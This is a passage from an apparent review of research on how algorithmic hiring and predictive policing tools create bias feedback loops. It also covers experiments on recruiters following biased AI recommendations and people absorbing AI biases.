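Evidence from real policies is mixed. Li and colleagues cite Miller (2017), who found that temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation, and Whatley (1990), who found something similar when firms racially integrated after the First World War. Baek and Makhdoumi point to American colleges, which used affirmative action for decades until the Supreme Court banned it in 2023. Preliminary data show that Black enrollment then fell at three-quarters of colleges. That would fit a policy that never crossed the threshold, but they acknowledge that their model captures only one of many forces.

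### Patrols that find crime where they look

Predictive policing can produce a runaway loop in a different way. The software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and patrols add the crimes they discover to those records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues model this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) as an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same color goes into the urn.

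Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A sensible split, proportional to these rates, would send 52% of patrols to B, but in the urn model all of them eventually go there. If B already has 60% of the balls, the chance of adding a ball for B on a given day is 0.60 × 0.11 = 6.6%, and the chance of adding one for A is 0.40 × 0.10 = 4%. B therefore gets 62% of the new balls, more than its current share, so its share keeps rising. If the crime rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial balls and early luck.

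Residents' crime reports slow this process but do not stop it. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland. The first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but when the records contained only crimes that patrols had discovered, the simulation sent every patrol there.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find there. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct split. The remedy assumes that patrols find crime, and residents report it, at its true rate in every area, which is doubtful.

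A hiring tool would make the same mistake if it ranked colleges by how many good employees each had supplied. A college that supplied nine-tenths of the firm's hires would then look nine times as good as an equally good college that supplied one-tenth. Comparing the share of each college's hires who did well avoids this error, though the estimate for the second college would be based on fewer people.

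This kind of loop also occurs without advanced software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was less biased on average than hot-spots policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to find high-crime areas. But the bias of predictive policing grew faster, so it might become the more biased method over a longer period. In some cases the loop sent too many officers to white neighborhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities had found.

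### Applicants who stop investing in skills

The models above keep people's abilities fixed, but in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993), workers decide whether to acquire a skill that a better job requires. Employers see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result, and they set a stricter standard for a group if they believe fewer of its members have the skill. A worker facing standard *s* acquires the skill if its cost is at most *ω*[*F*ᵤ(*s*) − *F*_q(*s*)], where *ω* is the value of the better job to the worker, and *F*ᵤ(*s*) and *F*_q(*s*) are the chances that an unskilled and a skilled worker score below *s*.

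An example with invented numbers, based on Coate and Loury's simplest version, shows how a belief can be self-fulfilling. Skilled workers pass a test 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30%, while unskilled workers fail it 80% of the time and get an unclear result 20%. Promotion to the better job is worth 0.9 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across workers. An employer loses three times as much by promoting an unskilled worker as it gains by promoting a skilled one.

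- If employers promote workers with unclear results, the skill raises the chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. That is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so 72% of workers acquire it.
- If employers reject workers with unclear results, the skill raises the chance from 0% to 70%. That is worth 0.63, so 63% acquire it.

Promoting someone with an unclear result is profitable only if more than two-thirds of the group have the skill. Employers can therefore be generous to one group and strict with another that started out identical, and their experience will confirm both policies. The gap does not grow, but it persists because no single employer can change what workers expect from the whole market.

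Suppose a government requires employers to promote both groups at the same rate. Coate and Loury show that this rule can permanently end the stereotype or make it worse. If the disadvantaged group is only 5% of workers in the example, the cheapest way to comply is to promote some of its members who failed the test. The skill then matters less for promotion, so fewer members of the group acquire it. The share who have it falls from 63% to 54%, then 44%, and eventually 28%. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*.

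This differs from Baek and Makhdoumi's result that equal hiring rates are enough because the two models involve different problems. In Baek and Makhdoumi's model, the firm can't judge individuals from the group well, and hiring more of them improves its judgment. In Coate and Loury's model, employers already know the group's average correctly, and the lower standard changes how workers behave. Equal rates are therefore more likely to help if the main obstacle is employers' lack of experience with a group, and less likely to help if they remove the reward for acquiring a skill.

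Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt the patronizing equilibrium. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the outcome in which the stereotype disappears, but participants invested more than they would in the patronizing equilibrium. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure outcome.

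Microsoft Research describes an extension of Coate and Loury's model in which an institution keeps updating its algorithm. In its example, a university admits students with SAT scores above 1400, although qualified students from one group can score as low as 1200. Students from that group then have less reason to become qualified, because it may not get them in. As a result, fewer qualified applicants score between 1200 and 1500, and the university raises its cutoff to 1500. Using a separate rule for each group can help, but it can also keep a group's qualification rate low when scores predict qualification imperfectly. Subsidizing the cost of becoming qualified helps the disadvantaged group in either case.

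### When biased selection favors the excluded group

In the loops described so far, a group that starts behind stays behind or falls further. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal works the other way. In the earlier example, the model was trained on the performance of people hired by a prejudiced manager. It scored Black applicants at 80% and white applicants at 70%, although the true average was 50% in both groups.

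Suppose the employer now hires everyone with that CV based on the score alone. The new hires include weak and strong applicants from both groups, and half of each group do well. If the employer retrains the model on these new hires, both scores fall to 50%. Retraining corrects an estimate that is too high because the employer hires those applicants and sees how they perform. When an estimate is too low, the employer doesn't hire the applicants and so never sees how they would have performed.

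The correction would not occur if the employer trained the model on the manager's decisions or counted rejected applicants as failures. Those labels would give Black applicants lower scores than white applicants, so the gap could grow, as it did in the career-break example.

Bias reversal also creates a risk for programs that lower the hiring bar. Suppose the manager keeps the bar at 50% for white applicants but lowers it to 30% for Black applicants. The Black hires then have a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of doing well, so their average is 60%, compared with 70% for the white hires. A model trained on their performance would rate Black applicants lower, although the groups are equally able. Rambachan and Roth warn that data from a decision-maker who practices explicit affirmative action could have this effect.

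Baek and Makhdoumi's drastic program avoids this problem only because their firm already knows each group's true average skill. An employer that doesn't know this could recruit more widely or interview more people instead of lowering the bar, or it could adjust the model to account for how the employer selected its hires.

Rambachan and Roth's simulation with New York police searches is evidence that the choice of label matters. They withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated officers became more biased against Black people, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model that predicted whether officers would search someone placed more there. The simulation trained each model only once, so it doesn't show what happens after repeated retraining.

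### A model that tries unfamiliar candidates

An employer can learn about a group it rarely hires by deliberately interviewing some of the group's members, instead of waiting for a lucky error. Computer scientists call this kind of decision a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. A gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or try others that might pay better (exploration).

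Li and colleagues built a model that explores. It gives each applicant the score

estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × √((*X* − *X̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*X* − *X̄*)),

where *X* lists the applicant's features, *X̄* is the average applicant, and *V* measures how much variation the training data contain for each feature. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is larger for applicants with features that are rare in the data.

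Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores applicants by adding 1.96 times the uncertainty in its estimate to their estimated chance of being hired. Applicants with a common profile have an estimate of 12% and an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, so they score about 14%. Applicants with a rare profile have an estimate of 9% and an uncertainty of 5 points, so they score 18.8% and the model selects them first. If interviews confirm the 9% estimate and reduce the uncertainty to 2 points, their score drops to 12.9% and the model returns to the common profile. If the interviews instead raise the estimate to 13%, with the same 2-point uncertainty, their score is 16.9% and the model keeps selecting them.

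The researchers gave this model and the ordinary model described earlier the same initial estimates and retrained both on the same schedule, so the exploration bonus accounts for the difference between them.

| Who selected applicants for interview | Black and Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
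| Retrained model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Retrained model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

Compared with the ordinary model, exploration raised the share of selected applicants who were Black or Hispanic nearly sixfold and lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points. The exploring model had no diversity target. Even when the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from its inputs, it selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

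The hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Applicants were randomly assigned to recruiters, some of whom granted interviews far more readily than others, so Li and colleagues checked the estimates by looking at applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Among these applicants, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired than those it scored low, and were also more often Black or Hispanic.

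The 24.3% may overstate what the company would see over a longer period. The old records held outcomes only for people the company had interviewed, so the model stayed uncertain about unusual applicants for longer than a live system would and kept giving them large bonuses. Li and colleagues also note that the bonuses shrink as the model learns, so the gains would not last if the newly selected applicants proved weaker.

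A more serious limit is that exploration corrects a lack of data but not a biased label, and the label here is the company's own hiring decision. If interviewers discriminate against Black applicants, exploration will give the model an accurate estimate of their low chance of being hired, and the model will select fewer of them once the bonus shrinks. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using such models for hiring, so there is no evidence yet from regular use.

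### The conditions that separate the outcomes

Even without a biased model or employer, chance can create a gap between identical groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) studies a program with limited places, such as a selective college, that admits the best-qualified people and improves their prospects or those of the next generation. If the program benefits both groups equally, gaps appear at random and then fade. They are larger in small populations, and they last longer when the program strongly affects people's success.

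However, a random gap between groups can become permanent if the group that happens to be ahead gets even a slight extra advantage, for example through better networks. In hiring, employee referrals could provide such an advantage if people mostly recommend others from their own group.

The direction of a loop therefore depends on several features of the hiring process.

| Feature | Discrimination tends to grow if | It tends to persist if | It tends to shrink if |
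|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants in the data | The employer counts them as failures | The employer leaves them out | The employer interviews some of them to learn more |
| Knowledge about a group | It fades when the firm stops hiring from the group | It stays the same, including its errors | New evidence arrives from hires or other groups |
| The model's error about a group | Low scores produce more negative labels | The estimate is too low, so nobody tests it | The estimate is too high, so the employer hires people and finds out |
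| Applicants' response | They invest less as their chances fall | They invest as little as employers expect | Training becomes cheaper or better rewarded |
| Advantage for the leading group | Success brings further advantages | The program has a strong effect, so gaps fade slowly | Success brings no extra advantage |

These are tendencies, and one employer can fit several columns at once. It might gain new evidence by interviewing more people from an unfamiliar group, while its managers bias the hiring labels by holding those people to a higher standard. Most of these models assume that the employer follows a fixed rule or carries out the algorithm's choice, but a recruiter can accept a recommendation for one candidate and ignore it for the next.

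## What do recruiters do with a biased recommendation?

A biased recommendation affects hiring only to the extent that the recruiter follows it. *Reliance* measures how much a decision changes when the recommendation changes. Suppose a tool raises women's share of its shortlist from 30% to 50%, and their share of interview invitations rises from 30% to 40%. The interview share rose half as much as the shortlist share, so reliance is 0.5. Reliance is 1 for a recruiter who copies the tool and 0 for one who ignores it.

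Relying heavily on a tool makes sense if the tool is good, but people can also do so out of habit. *Automation bias* is the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own checking. Researchers first studied it in aviation and health care (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 2024). It can lead to a commission error, in which someone follows bad advice, such as a high score for a weak candidate. In an omission error, someone misses a problem, such as a false claim on a CV, because the system did not flag it.

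People may also follow advice only when it fits what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call *selective adherence*. In their experiments, cited by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessment if it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A recruiter who behaved this way would correct a tool's errors about some groups but accept its errors about others.

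### An experiment with racially biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how closely people follow a biased tool. They recruited US residents online and obtained usable data on 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. The decisions covered eight high-status occupations, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

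For each vacancy, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. To give these four similar qualifications, the researchers generated work histories with a language model, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the closest ratings for each occupation. The fifth candidate had experience in the wrong field and served as an attention check. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships signaled their race. One might have been treasurer of a Black student union, for example.

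Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got the two places.

Participants saw no recommendations for the first vacancy. For the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations of different strengths, in random order. A neutral recommendation named one white and one non-white candidate. A severely biased one named both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates when ranking résumés, and used either those rates or the same rates in favor of non-white candidates.

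| Recommendation | High-status jobs: recommendations favoring white candidates | High-status jobs: participants choosing more white candidates | Low-status jobs: recommendations favoring white candidates | Low-status jobs: participants choosing more white candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, toward white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
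| Moderate, toward the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, toward white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, toward the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without recommendations or with neutral ones, participants showed no clear racial preference. The gap between 41% and 54% for low-status jobs was not statistically significant. With biased recommendations, their choices shifted toward the race the tool favored. Between the two severe versions, the share who chose more white candidates for high-status jobs rose from 9% to 90%. Reliance was about 0.8 for high-status jobs and about 0.7 for low-status jobs. Participants slightly resisted the severe bias, but between the two moderate versions their choices moved about as far as the recommendations did.

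The headline figure of 90% is the chance that the favored group got two of the three places, not the share of places it received. With no preference, that chance would be 50%. Under severe bias toward white candidates in high-status jobs, participants chose about 95% of the qualified white candidates and 55% of the others, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio could not have fallen below 0.5, because at least one place always went to the other group. Moderate bias in the same direction gives a ratio of about 0.71, which is also below the 0.8 warning line.

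Wilson and colleagues looked for traits that made people more or less susceptible to biased recommendations. Hiring experience, familiarity with AI and stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict people's choices. Neither did scores on an implicit association test, which infers associations from reaction times, although taking the test beforehand may have shifted some choices.

Participants' opinions of the recommendations helped predict their choices, but a low opinion protected against some biases more than others. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that matched the common stereotype, with white candidates favored for high-status jobs and others for low-status jobs, changed choices by only about 4 percentage points on average. Severe bias against the stereotype changed them by 49 points. The researchers suggest that people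 recognize a familiar bias more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions after making their choices, so the choices may have partly influenced the opinions.

The main result is strong evidence that recommendations can cause biased choices, because the researchers controlled what the tool recommended. But the four qualified candidates were nearly interchangeable, so participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a weaker candidate. Real recruiters also face close calls, especially near a cutoff, but the experiment does not show that they would pass over a clearly better candidate to follow the tool.

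The participants were members of the public and earned the same amount whichever candidate they chose. The researchers excluded the 15% of original trials in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 trials because of an error in how often the tool had recommended each group. Without recommendations, participants chose evenly between the groups, which may also be unusual, since field experiments with real employers have found a preference for white names.

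### Two companies, two results

Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex completed between April 2023 and July 2025, involving about 1.35 million contacts with candidates. For 37,070 jobs, recruiters looked at the recommender's list of 100 people before searching the CV database. For the other 21,695, they skipped the list.

The table shows women's selection rate divided by men's, calculated among everyone with a CV online. For the recommendations, Kaya and Bogers counted only as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter contacted. The recommendation ratio therefore shows what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the top candidates automatically.

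| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's rate |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, people from the list | 0.791 |
| – of these, people found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

These recruiters passed on only part of the recommender's bias. In the jobs where they looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the top recommendations and 0.791 among the people they contacted from it. The pool of candidates also became more balanced as recruiters examined it more closely. In these jobs, the ratio was 0.734 for everyone whose summary the recruiter saw, 0.783 for those whose CV the recruiter opened, and 0.854 for those contacted.

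The reason is not obvious. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, so a recruiter who wanted to contact more women would have had to guess candidates' sex from the rest of the CV. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not. Recruiters may instead have judged candidates' fit differently from the recommender, and its mistakes happened to affect women more. The recommender may have learned its bias from the period before September 2021, when recruiters could still see names and photos.

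The comparison between recruiters who looked at the list and those who skipped it is weaker evidence. The difference in the table is 0.041. Kaya and Bogers report 0.063 in their text, but that is the gap between the people recruiters found by searching after they looked at the list (0.876) and the people contacted by recruiters who skipped it (0.813).

Recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the recommendations, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. The top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 in jobs where recruiters looked and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in jobs where they didn't look. The two groups of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before recruiters chose anyone. Differences between the jobs could explain much of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the recommender.

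The ratios also compare women and men among all CVs online, not just among people qualified for each job, so they depend partly on which occupations the vacancies were in. Comparing within job categories partly corrects for this, and women were still underrepresented among the people contacted in about 85% of the 87 categories. The ratio was 0.49 in iron and metal work and 0.73 in childcare, where most CVs belong to women, but 1.39 in executive management. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation, so a few unusually biased recruiters do not account for the pattern.

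Contacting more women did not appear to produce worse matches. Jobs with more balanced contact lists had a very slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates. But Jobindex, which employs Kaya, does not know whom employers eventually hired, so the study could not measure bias at later stages. Jobindex also never retrained the recommender during the 27 months, so recruiters' choices could not make it more or less biased.

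*After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic recruitment at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using the company's employment records and job applications. Diversity fell under algorithmic recruitment, although the company had hoped it would rise. Bursell and Roumbanis attribute the fall mainly to an unintended interaction between people and the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm. They use the term *meta-algorithmic judgment* in explaining how recruiting managers respond when a company automates part of the process. If they are right, an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the problem.

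### Why people copy one model's bias and not another's

Similar participants doing the same task with the same interface can pass on one model's bias and reduce another's. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) found this in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, a follow-up to their earlier experiment with fictional candidates. They showed online participants slates of eight real biographies and asked them to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. A slate might contain four surgeons and four other physicians, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The researchers removed names from the biographies but left pronouns.

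This task has a right answer, so the researchers could check whether participants found real female surgeons as often as real male surgeons. That is the comparison behind equal opportunity. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from one of three models:

- a random model, which picked four people by chance
- a bag-of-words model, which adds up a weight for each word in the biography
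- a neural network, which combines words in more complex ways

Participants saw only which four people the "AI" had picked, with no explanation, and could ignore it.

Both trained models were much more accurate than the participants, and both made participants more accurate, but their effects on bias differed. In the table, a positive number means that women who had the occupation were more likely to be picked than men who did, and a negative number means the reverse.

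| Gap in percentage points | People alone | Bag-of-words model alone | People with bag-of-words model | Neural network alone | People with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | −6 | −16 | −16 | −7 | −3 |
| Paralegal | +9 | +23 | +15 | +11 | +3 |
| Teacher | +10 | +4 | +7 | +3 | +2 |

With the bag-of-words model, the gap for surgeons grew from 6 points to 16, the same as the model's gap. With the neural network, it shrank to 3 points. Peng and colleagues describe the neural network as unbiased, but their results show statistically significant gaps for paralegals, surgeons and physicians. People who used it had smaller gaps than the model did, so they did not simply copy its recommendations.

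Part of the explanation is that participants relied on the two models to different degrees. When the bag-of-words model was wrong about someone, participants agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation. For the neural network, the range was 50% to 66%, close to the figures for random recommendations. The researchers suggest that people trust the simpler model's choices more because they find them easier to understand. For example, a person who reads "patients" and "surgery" in a biography would take it for a surgeon's, and a model that counts words would classify it the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

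Some of the variation may also be unrelated to the models. Participants who saw random recommendations favored male surgeons by 13 points, although those recommendations had no significant gender gap. Even so, the paralegal results suggest that we can't reliably predict the bias of assisted decisions from the model's bias alone. The neural network's own gap was slightly larger than that of unaided participants, but participants who used the network had a smaller gap.

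### Correcting a score without noticing the bias

A person can override a biased score without noticing a pattern in the scores. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 German speakers, most of them without hiring experience, to assess candidates for a management job and a software job. Each job had eight male applicants, each with a photo, a name, a short work history and a score from 0 to 100 that participants could change with a slider. For half of the participants, applicants with a Turkish background scored about ten points lower than equally qualified Germans. The other half saw nearly equal scores for equal qualifications.

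Participants changed the biased scores slightly more than the unbiased ones. Overall, they raised Turkish applicants' scores and lowered German applicants' scores, though some did the reverse. The final shortlist was fixed in advance, so their changes could not affect it.

Afterwards, only 54 of the 130 participants who had seen biased scores said that the algorithm favored Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who had seen unbiased scores said the same, so some of the 54 may have been guessing. People who made larger changes were no more likely to report the bias, perhaps because they treated each low score as a separate mistake. If so, an employer that depends on recruiters to report a faulty tool would hear about a few odd scores at most.

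This experiment provides only weak support for selective adherence. Participants with more negative feelings toward Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but those feelings explained about 5% of the variation. Only one of three measures of attitudes toward Turkish people was related to how much participants edited the scores, and only for the management job.

### Better tools and less attention

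People may not think it's worth the effort to check a recommendation if the tool is usually right. Dell'Acqua uses a mathematical model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* to show that a more accurate tool can therefore lead to worse decisions.

In a simplified example, a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter and a wrong one is worth 0. The effort of checking carefully subtracts 0.2, but checking always reveals the right answer. If the tool is right 75% of the time, following it blindly is worth 0.75 on average, while checking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the recruiter checks and makes no mistakes. If the tool is right 85% of the time, following it blindly is worth 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of the decisions wrong. In reality, recruiters who check still make some errors, which shrinks or removes the weaker tool's advantage.

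Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 applications for a software job. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international test of adult skills. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with a tool knew its accuracy, and all the recruiters could earn a bonus for correct decisions.

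Recruiters followed the 85% tool more often than the 75% tool and spent less time on each application. They were also less accurate with the 85% tool, but the difference was statistically significant only when the measure accounted for their confidence in each decision. Most of the weaker tool's benefit came from more experienced recruiters, because they were more willing to depart from its advice, but this willingness hurt their performance when the tool was perfect.

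On average, recruiters made better decisions with any of the tools than with none. Ethan Mollick's popular retelling in *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*, wrongly states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those without AI.

The errors in this experiment concerned mathematical ability, not any group of applicants, but the same mechanism could matter for discrimination. A tool that is accurate for most applicants but underrates a small minority would have a good overall record, so recruiters would have little reason to check its scores for that minority.

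### What could explain the different results

Recommendations may have pulled choices toward the tool's bias both at Jobindex and in the study by Wilson and colleagues, even though the results seem to contradict each other. For the same set of Danish jobs, the ratio was 0.791 among people whom recruiters contacted from the list and 0.876 among those they found themselves. The Danish recruiters could limit this influence in ways the American participants could not. The conditions differed in several ways at once.

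| | Who decided | What revealed the group | Form of the recommendation | How close the candidates were | Could people search further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Members of the public | Names and memberships | Some of five candidates marked | Nearly equal, apart from one | No |
| Kaya and Bogers | Professional recruiters | Little, since names, photos and gender were hidden | Optional list of 100 | Varied | Yes |
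| Peng and colleagues | Online workers | Pronouns | Four of eight candidates marked | Four right answers, hard to identify | No |
| Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach | Mostly people without hiring experience | Names and photos | Score already filled in | Matched pairs | No |

*Visible group cues* could increase or reduce bias. A recruiter who sees names can discriminate by name, but can also notice that every recommended candidate is white. Hiding names prevents both. Recruiters at Jobindex had no easy way to see that their list contained too few women, so any correction they made probably came from looking at other things.

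*How close the candidates are in quality* affects what a recruiter loses by following the tool. The American participants had little reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so the recommendation could decide their choice. Bigger differences between candidates give a recruiter more grounds to disagree with the tool. In the German experiment, applicants with matching work histories appeared on the same page, which made an inconsistent score easier to notice.

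*Time pressure* was strong in the American experiment, where participants had less than a minute per résumé. At Jobindex, the ratio varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because recruiters are told to spend less time on each job in busy periods, but they did not test this. The more balanced results at later stages fit the idea that closer reading helps, but recruiters also gave a closer reading to candidates they already liked.

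The evidence on *expertise* is mixed. Experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment relied less on the tool, but hiring experience made no detectable difference in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Many participants in the latter had only a little hiring experience, so the two results may not conflict. Relying less on a biased tool also doesn't guarantee fairness, since experts may depart from it because of their own bias.

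*Defaults*, meaning what happens if a person does nothing, could matter too. A prefilled score stays the same unless someone changes it, and it can act as an anchor, keeping later estimates close to it. German participants changed scores less for the software job than for the management job, perhaps because they knew less about software and relied more on the score they were given. At Jobindex, people on the list were contacted only if a recruiter chose them.

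The most important difference may be that recruiters at Jobindex could search beyond the list. In the American experiment, nobody could look for more candidates, so every extra place for one group came from the other. At Jobindex, the overall ratio of 0.854 implies that when recruiters looked at the list, only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from it. If those recruiters had relied on the list alone, their ratio would have been about 0.79, below the 0.813 of colleagues who never looked at it. Software that hides everyone below a cutoff prevents recruiters from correcting its recommendations this way.

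## Do people keep a bias they picked up from an algorithm?

A recruiter who follows a biased recommendation makes one biased decision, but if the recruiter also learns from it, the bias can affect candidates the tool never scored and can persist after the tool is gone. This feedback can occur without retraining the model. Correcting the model may therefore not be enough to remove the bias, because recruiters who worked with the old version may still have it. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks unrelated to hiring.

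### A small bias that grows inside a model

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, began with a slight bias in human judgement. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Each answer was correct for half of the groups, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

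The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups of faces as "more sad". The same network showed almost no bias when they trained it on the correct answers, so its design was not the cause.

The main cause was noise in the training labels. Participants were right only 63% of the time, which made their answers hard to predict from the faces, so the network could gain some accuracy by leaning toward the more common answer. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point tilt toward "more sad", and its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same tilt, the network answered "more sad" every time. That strategy is right 53% of the time on random labels, and no other does better.

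Recruiters' choices are probably noisy too, so a model trained on them could exaggerate a slight preference in the same way. A tool that reports a score might exaggerate it less than one that outputs only yes or no, because a score of 53% can represent a slight preference.

Next, 50 new participants judged 150 groups of faces alone and showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They switched in 33% of disagreements. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers rose from 51% in the first block of 50 to 61% in the last. Participants had started to apply the network's bias to new groups of faces before seeing its answers for them.

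The researchers also ran a version with people in place of the network. A second group studied the original participants' answers and then judged new faces, choosing "more sad" 55% of the time. A third group saw the second group's answers and did not become more biased. In two more versions, the researchers misled participants about whose answers they saw.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block | Switched when the answers disagreed |
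|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
| People | Network | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | No clear change (average 51.5%) | No clear change | 11% |

The first and last rows differ partly because the network's answers were more biased than people's. The top two rows are a fairer comparison because the same network gave the answers in both. Participants' bias grew by about 11 points when they knew the answers came from a network and by 5 when they thought the answers came from a person.

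The researchers did not train a second network on the more biased answers, so the experiment shows each step of the loop once, but not what happens after several rounds.

### From moving dots to financial managers

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen moved to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by 25 points on average. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it. Their average bias still rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Another 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

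People can also learn to be more accurate from an algorithm. With an algorithm that was always right, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot found that the two had equal effects. A tool may therefore influence recruiters who feel unaffected by it.

The third experiment is closest to hiring. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, produced white men in 85% of its portraits of a financial manager. Fifty participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were always a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black. Participants then viewed the generated portraits, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the portraits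 and 38% afterwards. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

The second round of choices followed immediately, and participants knew that the portraits were supposed to show financial managers. Some may have answered in line with what they had just seen without changing their view of the profession. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that they did not test whether the effect lasts.

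### What happens when the advice stops

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants advice from a simulated AI and later removed it. The participants diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The AI was right about most samples but always wrongly called those with 40% dark cells positive. People who worked without the AI rarely made this mistake.

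In the second of three experiments, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI's advice and then 25 without it, while 99 others never had advice. In the third, one group had advice only in the first half, and another only in the second. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, later repeated the test with a similar error and added a group that first read a warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes.

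| Error rate on the samples the AI got wrong | With advice | After advice stopped | People without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% (before their advice began) |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, with warning | 32% | 15% | 6% |

The errors clearly persisted in the three groups that had no warning. In the third experiment of 2023, the small drop in errors after the advice stopped was not statistically significant. Practicing without advice first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI began advising them. The warned group's error rate of 15% did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24% or from the 6% among people who never had advice, so the benefit of the warning is uncertain.

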